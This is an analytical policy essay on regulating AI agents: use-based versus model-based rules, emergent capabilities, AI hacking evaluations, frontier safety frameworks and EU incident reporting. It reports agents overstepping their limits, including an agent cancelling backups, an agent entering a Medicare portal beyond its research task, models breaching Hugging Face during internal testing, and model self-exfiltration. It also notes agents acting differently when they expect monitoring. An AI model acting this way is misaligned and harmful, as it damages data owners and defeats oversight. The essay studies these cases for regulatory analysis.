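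*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) gives an example that fits agents better. A huge, advanced model that only writes text cannot act on anything, while a smaller, older model can do a great deal if someone runs it in a loop and lets it change a database. The software-costs agent could cancel the backups whether it ran on a large model or a small one, so a rule triggered by model size would treat the two cases differently for no good reason.

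Wang and colleagues compare this with European law on genetically modified crops. The law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material in a laboratory. Seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes and can also yield commercially useful traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls this kind of response "perverse innovation" because it obeys the text of a rule while defeating its aim. AI developers could similarly find a training method that stays below a legal threshold but produces an equally dangerous model.

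The comparison is a good argument against writing rules around a technique, but companies can also avoid rules on use. A provider that excludes recruitment from the uses its policy allows is doing something similar to the seed producers, and it only has to change a few words. Rules on use therefore work only if regulators check what a product is really for, as the Commission's draft tries to do.

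Wang and colleagues also see advantages in rules about technology, which can be clear, easy to check, and applicable before anyone deploys a system. They give an example for each of their three conditions for accepting such rules.

Nuclear power illustrates the first condition, that rules on use are impractical. Nuclear accidents do such severe and lasting damage that governments control the materials and the plants instead of waiting for harm. Fake intimate images of real people illustrate the second, that the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. AI can produce these images cheaply and in large numbers, so a law might require image generators to have filters that block them. Facial recognition, whose use by government some American states and cities have restricted, illustrates the third, that the benefits outweigh the costs.

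These conditions allow more than the main recommendation suggests. Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control over advanced systems, call for technology-specific rules. So they disagree with premise 4 mostly about ordinary harms.

The second condition is also hard to apply to catastrophes. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be evidence-based, but they acknowledge that catastrophic risks often have little or no historical data and that nobody can give them a precise probability. Depending on how strictly a regulator interprets the condition, it could reject every such rule until the first disaster or accept any frightening scenario.

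The software-costs agent does not meet even the first condition. Without mentioning AI, a law could require every company whose customers depend on its data to keep a tested backup, much as DORA does for financial firms. The gap would then be in the law on backups, and a new trigger based on the model would be an indirect way to fill it.

Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look beyond AI to the whole "risk chain", the steps by which an intention becomes a harm. Someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen needs an idea and biological data, and must then produce a living organism, grow it, test it and spread it. AI may help most with the early steps. Governments can still monitor the supply of biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories, and these measures work whichever AI model the person used.

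The same method suggests a remedy for the lost backups. The chain ends when the storage company erases the data, so if storage companies had to keep data for 30 days after a cancellation, the customer could recover it whether an agent, an employee or a thief had cancelled the service.

But AI can weaken these barriers. Wang and colleagues warn that it may merge several steps into one, find a route that avoids controlled materials, or make the work faster and cheaper. The approach also requires a point in the chain where somebody can intervene. For a dangerous pathogen, that point may be a laboratory supplier. But when an agent publishes a trade secret, the harm may be done before anyone else is involved.

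### Whether an open-ended goal is a use

Rules on how an AI system is used can apply only if its use can be identified. The instruction "cut our software costs" does not clearly describe a use, and "help with whatever I need" is even vaguer.

Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act's concept of intended purpose does not work for agents. The goal is known, but nobody can predict, certify or specify in law the actions the agent will take to reach it. An agent with five options at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions (5²⁰), more than any provider can examine.

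A provider cannot know the order in which the agent will read the contracts, but this does not support the claim that every step is unforeseeable. Anyone could foresee that an agent with this goal and the power to cancel services will cancel some of them, and that one of those might be important. Similarly, an employer knows not to give a new member of staff the keys to the safe, even without being able to list everything that person will do.

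Faroldi makes the argument better. A provider could declare that its agent's purpose is "helping users", but that is too broad to help anyone identify risks. Any purpose narrow enough to help would misdescribe a product that people buy because it does many things. A coding agent can be misused in far more ways than a coffee machine because it can write almost any program.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned that an agent's purposes might be too wide. Osmond and Jego reply that an agent is strictly bound by its system prompt (its standing instructions) and by the tools it can use. If an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, they argue, a developer has failed to restrict its access.

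On this view, a regulator can define an agent's use by its permissions and setting, even if its goal is open-ended. "An agent that can read contracts and cancel services at a 40-person software firm" is quite a specific description. Giving the same assistant access to a hospital's appointments system would be a different use with different risks. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose leaves room for such descriptions because it refers to the context and conditions of use.

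Permissions also reduce how many of the 95 trillion sequences someone has to examine. If the agent cannot cancel a service without approval, no sequence that includes an unapproved cancellation can occur.

A known setting also makes testing more practical. Faroldi suggests treating risk as a property of an agent and its environment together. One measure is the expected gap between what the agent does and the best it could have done, which requires knowing that best. Another adds up the ways the agent might break fixed rules, weighted by their probability. A company could run the software-costs agent 3,000 times in a copy of its own systems and count how often it deletes a last copy. If it never did, and the runs were independent, the company could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As Faroldi says, this works only where the setting is sufficiently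 closed. The figure would not carry over to another company.

Defining use by permissions has its own weaknesses. Some permissions are almost as general as the model. An agent that can only send email could still promise a supplier a contract, resign on its user's behalf or send a confidential file to a newspaper. Permissions also don't "strictly bound" what an agent can do. In July, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face even though they had no direct access to the internet.

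Providers classify their systems before sale, usually before deployers have chosen the permissions. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer that downloads an openly available model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly, and gives it access to a live database. This greatly changes what the system can do, yet Osmond and Jego find no clear rule in the Act on who is responsible for the result. Article 25 covers a deployer that gives a system a high-risk purpose, but permission to change a customer database is not a listed purpose, however dangerous it may be.

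The European Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, which don't include general office work. The legislature would have to change the Act to regulate a use such as deleting a company's records without approval.

Such a change would fit Wang and colleagues' general approach, because the duty would follow from what the deployer lets the system do, regardless of which model it uses. The change would still depend on somebody knowing what the system could do with each permission. A company that lets an agent run code to tidy spreadsheets may not know that the agent can also break into other computers, and the model's developer may not have known either.

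## Capabilities that appear unexpectedly

A company may know exactly which systems its agent can reach and still misjudge what the agent is able to do there. Researchers often call a surprising ability "emergent", but the word has at least three meanings:

1. The ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.
2. Nobody forecast the ability, or nobody forecast when it would arrive.
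3. People discover the ability only after release, when the model is already in use.

An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in the others. It might be absent from every small model but arrive in the year everyone expected and show up in the developer's first test. A model could also have an ability for years without anyone thinking to look for it.

The third meaning matters most to a regulator, because the people who could take precautions don't know that they need to. The second matters to legislators, who have to write rules before the models exist. The first is mostly about how models learn, and matters to the law only because it makes the other two kinds of surprise more likely. "Release" also needs a broad reading, as the date when a model can first affect anything outside the laboratory, because OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during an internal test.

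### Sudden jumps and how to score them

The first meaning comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected tests on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of training compute, then much higher at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute.

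Another test asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much more computing power and no major change of design. GPT-3's developers had misjudged what would fix the failure, so a model's failure on a test is not reliable evidence that the next model will fail too.

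Wei and colleagues noted that many of their tests gave no credit for partly correct answers, which could make gradual progress look sudden. When they measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer, even small models were improving while their scores stayed flat. But they still could not predict when a score would jump, and they also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

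In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a general objection to claims that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* According to Quanta Magazine, they scored addition problems by how much of the answer was correct and found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right. The sudden jump in performance had come from marking whole answers right or wrong. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

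### Thirty steps in a row

If a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p³⁰.

| Success per step | Average steps correct, out of 30 | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

Suppose a model's accuracy on each step of a 30-step task rises from 90% to 99%. The average number of correct steps rises only from 27 to 29.7, but if errors are independent, the model becomes about 17 times as likely to complete the whole task correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sudden jump in measured success doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

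The risk may still have changed suddenly. A fraudster who must pass 30 checks to empty an account gets nothing for passing 29, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure this harm. A bank that faces 100 such attempts a year could expect about 4 to succeed with the first model and 74 with the second.

The risk of other harms rises gradually as models improve. If a human criminal can do the steps that a model gets wrong, a model that manages 27 of an attack's 30 steps already saves the criminal most of the work. A test that counts only complete attacks will show this risk too late.

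The same arithmetic applies when the model stays the same but its set-up changes. Suppose an agent with a 0.90 chance of success at each step can notice a failure and try once more. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and the chance of completing the whole task rises from 4% to 74%. Real gains would usually be smaller, since a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. But a test without retries could still badly underestimate what the model can do for someone who allows them.

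Smooth progress sometimes makes forecasting easier, but a small uncertainty about each step can become a large uncertainty about the whole task. An evaluator who expects the next model to succeed on 97% of steps, give or take two percentage points, can only predict that it will complete a 30-step task between 21% and 74% of the time, which is too wide a range to support much planning.

### What researchers can now predict

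Some sudden gains in capability remain when researchers change the scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models' loss, their average error in predicting text, during training. Scores on two large exams improved only once the loss fell below a certain level. The pattern was the same when they instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer.

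*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random starting conditions and tested them on longer numbers than they were trained on. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. One training run can therefore be a poor guide to the next, even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, so pass/fail scoring is unlikely to explain them.

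Forecasting of AI capabilities has improved most under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that a model's accuracy under those conditions often follows a simple curve as training compute increases, but that the pattern frequently breaks down in realistic settings. One reason is post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Post-training often brings out latent abilities, so two models that used similar amounts of compute can differ widely. The study therefore estimates what the best post-trained models achieve at each level of compute, which is more useful for assessing danger than the average.

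*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) contains the most precise forecasts so far. It predicts when models acquire "induction", roughly the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. This ability depends on a simpler component that records which word came before each word. In 30 small models with identical settings, the time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The typical lead time was about 15% of the training run.

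The method then passed tests on two kinds of model that the researchers had not used to develop it. They also built an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons. In that language, the simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, but a more complex rule avoided the error. This is progress, but it works for a known ability with a known precursor in a small model, and nobody has a comparable warning sign for the ability to break into a hardened network.

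Researchers still disagree about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes the question as contested. A regulator can leave it open, because the evidence on both sides is consistent with a full chain of steps failing in one model and working in the next.

### Hacking as the current case

AI models' hacking ability has changed quickly in 2026. In April Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It restricted access because of the model's hacking skills. In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It separated finding a weakness in software from exploiting one, since an attacker needs to do both.

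Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on its ability to find flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed far more serious flaws than usual in April and May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the model examined curl, which had already been heavily checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

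Seven months is a large lead, but the skill was already growing and then grew faster. The improvement looked more abrupt when models had to complete a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

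These figures also show that the simple formula can overestimate full success. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, an average of 22 steps would imply full success about 46% of the time, and an average of 16 would imply about 21%. The actual rates were 30% and zero. Real attacks probably include a few steps that are much harder than the rest, and a model that cannot do one of them may never finish, however reliable it is on the other steps.

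AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

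The test conditions make the result both more and less impressive. The models received a goal and no other guidance, and AISI had planted no route in. They devised experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main reservations:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
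- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.
- A mistake in setting up a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

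However, Zorz also reports AISI's view that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the results. The samples are also small. A model with a 76% success rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 11 attempts.

Graded tests of the same two models show a less dramatic difference than the change from never to always, which on its own suggests that GPT-6 Astra can do something quite new. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is by Irregular, the testing firm whose exercise let Gemini reach three real companies.

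| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | Never | All 11 completed runs |
| Irregular's complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's tasks on real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, elite | 0% | 0% |

The graded scores roughly doubled on most rows, so progress was fast but did not start from zero. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' account of the model. It does not help a company with a network like Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not threaten alone but its successor seriously could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concludes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

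The episode fits the first two meanings of "emergent" better than the third. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early tests could not rule out hacking ability at the "Critical" level, where its policy requires stronger safeguards. Testing therefore identified the possible ability before the public could use the model, but only after the model existed.

### When the model changes and the use does not

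AI models can become better at hacking without their developers aiming for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking skill increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A vendor that makes its office agent better at writing code may also make it better at breaking into computers.

Suppose the vendor of the software-costs agent switches it to a stronger model in March. The company's instruction, the agent's permissions and the vendor's description of its purpose all stay the same. In January, the agent stopped and reported the problem when it could not open the finance system, but with the stronger model it may be able to find a way in.

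AISI's models were told to break in, which leaves open whether an agent would try without such orders. A well-trained agent with its safeguards on should not. But the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was only supposed to be researching medical spending, so good instructions are not enough to prevent such behaviour.

A decision-centred rule isn't triggered here, because the agent makes no consequential decisions in either January or March. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which includes a change the provider had not planned for that affects whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. But an office agent usually isn't high-risk, and an update that doesn't change its intended purpose won't make it high-risk.

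A new version of a model can also be hard to recognise from its name. Epoch AI traced part of the argument over Mythos Preview to two versions of the model, an early one and a much stronger one that went to outside organisations in April. Some people had tested the early version and reasonably concluded that it was no better than its rival, GPT-5.5. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour would still occur about 18% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation, though, because the newer version also beat a second simulation that no model had passed before.

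### What re-testing would have to look for

Companies have managed software changes for decades, and updates to a model arguably need nothing new. Under change control, a company records each change, tests it before use and keeps the old version ready in case the new one fails. DORA already requires this of the insurer in Paris. A furniture retailer could put the same terms in its contract, with notice of every new model and the right to stay on the old one until the retailer has finished its tests.

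The usual test after an update checks that the software still does its job. This would catch many faults, such as an update that makes the agent misread dates in contracts. But the stronger agent would pass, probably with a better score than before, because it finds savings more reliably. The company would also have to test for things it never wanted the agent to do, including getting past a blocked login or using one system's password to enter another.

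A poorly chosen test can also hide the difference between two versions. If the test is too easy, both score near the maximum, which is partly why people underrated Mythos Preview. If it is too hard, both score zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not indicate how close the next model was, whereas its 27% on Irregular's attack scenarios showed that a model could already finish some attacks. A useful set of tests would record how far the agent gets as well as whether it finishes, and would allow it retries and a generous budget.

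Few deployers could build such tests, but running them is much cheaper than building them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a dozen runs would cost about $2,000, less than many companies spend on an annual audit. It would make sense for a developer or a public institute to test each new model once and share the results with everyone who uses it.

The deployer would still have to test its own controls, since nobody else knows where its backups are. A company that had put the old model through 3,000 trial runs would have to repeat them when the model changes. A control outside the agent, such as a block on deleting the only backup, still works after the change unless the new model can break into the system that enforces it.

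Even well-funded re-testing is limited, because testers can only look for abilities they have thought of. Simulated networks and benchmarks exist for hacking because people have worried about it for years. For an ability that nobody has thought of, the best available warning may be an improvement in more general skills. If hacking skill grows out of general skill at programming and working alone, a large improvement in either is a reason to test widely, even when the vendor presents the update as routine. The developer can measure that improvement before release, but a deployer will usually learn of it when the new version arrives.

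## How frontier-model frameworks work

A developer can test a new model before anyone else has it, so frontier frameworks put most of their duties on developers. The duties apply once a model is large or capable enough, or its developer is big enough, whether customers will use the model to rank job applicants or to write birthday cards. The software-costs agent would probably never trigger a decision-centred rule, but the developer of its underlying model may have had to check whether the model could break into other computers.

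The EU has the most detailed framework of this kind. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models sets out developers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with it gives a developer a presumption of conformity with the Act. They count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

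### From trigger to incident report

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is six computing operations per parameter per token, so the training run would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations.

That is just enough to trigger the EU's strictest duties for models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text current to 27 July 2026), the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with these capabilities counts as posing "systemic risk". The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way if it is equally capable. A developer must notify the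 AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when it expects a model in training to exceed the threshold.

The company also needs a written safety framework. According to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the framework sets out tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

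Next, the company identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must add any other risks that follow from what its model can do and meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers only risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model.

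The company then tests the model. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the tests must bring out what the model can do in practice, including as an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps, so a set of exam questions is not enough. The tests must also be open-ended enough to reveal abilities nobody expected, and independent outside evaluators have a key role. During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, such as when the model has used a certain amount of compute or gains access to new tools.

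The results show which tier the model has reached. Suppose the company's framework places a model in tier 2 if it can take over a weakly defended network and in tier 3 if it can take over a hardened one. The model takes over the first and gets two-thirds of the way through the second. The company should not simply record tier 2, because the Code calls for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty and later improvements in the model's abilities.

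If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or release it to a few customers first. The Code mostly leaves this choice to the company. It lists some safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but requires none of them. Gardhouse and colleagues found nothing specific in it about emergency stops.

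The company also decides whether to release the model and does not need the AI Office's approval. It must give the AI Office a report on its tests and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late.

After release, the company must report serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, the shortest deadlines in the Code are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company has ten days to report a death. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, it has 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that the company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the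 incident.

These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. In the Medicare case, even a five-day deadline might not have started for almost eight weeks, until OpenAI's review found the breach.

### Seven frameworks side by side

Two American states have adopted simpler versions. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed the vetoed SB 1047 and has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to be similar to the Californian law, and the amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

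The leading companies had written their own frameworks before any of these laws applied. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three name dangerous capabilities in advance and link them to safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

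The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the newest of the seven, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

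| Framework | Trigger | Harm it targets | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Over 10²⁵ operations (presumption), or Commission designation | Systemic risk, including four named kinds | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force, with amendments under study |
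| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Close to California's | Incident reports in 72 hours | Due to start January 2027 |
| Anthropic (February 2026 version) | Capability levels | Catastrophic harm, for example from biological weapons | No fixed reporting deadline | Company policy |
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | "High" or "Critical" capability | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No fixed reporting deadline | Company policy |
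| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | "Critical capability levels" | Severe harm, without a number | No fixed reporting deadline | Company policy |
| White House Accord | A company's agreement | – | Auditors by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |

The definitions of harm differ widely. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The EU's rules set no minimum number of deaths but require that a risk be able to spread at scale.

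Company policies are also easier to change than laws. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Both companies understandably worry about losing ground to less careful rivals, but this flexibility means outsiders can't be sure a company will keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage.

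SB 53 partly solves this, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty also gives the developer a reason to promise less, and the law lets it rewrite its framework as long as it publishes and explains the changes.

### Compute, company size and capability

Compute is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts and document it afterwards. The Act's preamble, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities. A fixed compute threshold predicts these less well over time.

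One objection to the compute threshold is that it covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, basing it on something other than compute, or giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but a year later it was still 10²⁵.

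A fixed compute threshold also misses models that are efficient to train. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁵ after about 3.3 years (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). The Institute for Law & AI, in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, expects models below California's threshold to soon outperform today's frontier. It also notes that public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above that threshold.

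Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses when it runs, although using more of that power can make the same model better at hacking.

Rules based on company size have different weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues credit California and New York with moving the trigger from the model to the developer, which avoids some of the difficulty of classifying models. But California's SB 53 still relies partly on the model, because a developer must report an incident only if it involves a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A revenue threshold also excludes smaller companies, so a developer with $400 million in revenue would not have to publish a safety framework in California, even if its model were as dangerous as OpenAI's.

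Capability is closer to what regulators care about, but testers have to measure it, and they mainly find the abilities they look for. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research in which agents behaved differently when they expected to be monitored.

The EU's definition adds another problem because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. A model that can break into a hardened network in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, but by then it may be well behind the frontier. A strict reading of the definition could then exclude it, even though the network's owner may be no safer. The compute presumption might still cover the model, which is one reason to keep a crude compute threshold alongside a better definition.

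### Perplexity as a yardstick

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring this gap by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026).

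Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the perplexity is:

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

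Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure. If a company trains a better model with the same computing power, perplexity falls. It is also continuous, so regulators would see steady progress that a pass/fail test can hide.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

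The objection about capability is strong for agents. In the earlier example of a 30-step task, letting an agent retry each failed step could raise its success rate from 4% to 74% without changing the model or its perplexity. A limit on perplexity would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the gains would barely register in perplexity, much as European seed producers switched to mutagenesis.

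Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but to game this limit they would make their models look worse. Suppose a model assigns the right word a probability of 0.8, for a perplexity of 1.25 on that word. The company could adjust the model's output so that this probability drops to 0.4 and every other word stays below it. The perplexity would double to 2.5, but the model would still pick the same word. An inspector with full access could probably detect this, but the limit would then depend on inspection as well as on the measured perplexity.

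Perplexity also depends on the text. A model may predict computer code very well and poems badly, so the companies would have to agree on a set of texts and keep them out of training data. Perplexity could then be a useful warning that a new model needs closer testing, but it would be a poor substitute for the tests because it does not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

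### How the EU rules met the incidents of 2026

The Commission says its rules already cover a model's whole life, with developers' duties applying "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A spokesperson responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

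The Act's text supports this less clearly than the Commission suggests. The definition of a general-purpose model, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a literal reading, the Act might impose no duties for a model that never leaves its developer's computers, regardless of what it does to other people's computers. But Recital 115, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

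Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts do not agree on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it is less clear whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) show in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the answer depends heavily on the definition of a "serious incident", which legislators wrote for AI systems and never adapted for models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, but "property" here seems to mean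 physical objects.

The Commission has tried to solve this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of its examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible because the Code lists cyberattacks by models among the risks developers must assess. But the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

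OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the breach. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident started but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had a clear duty to report the same damage.

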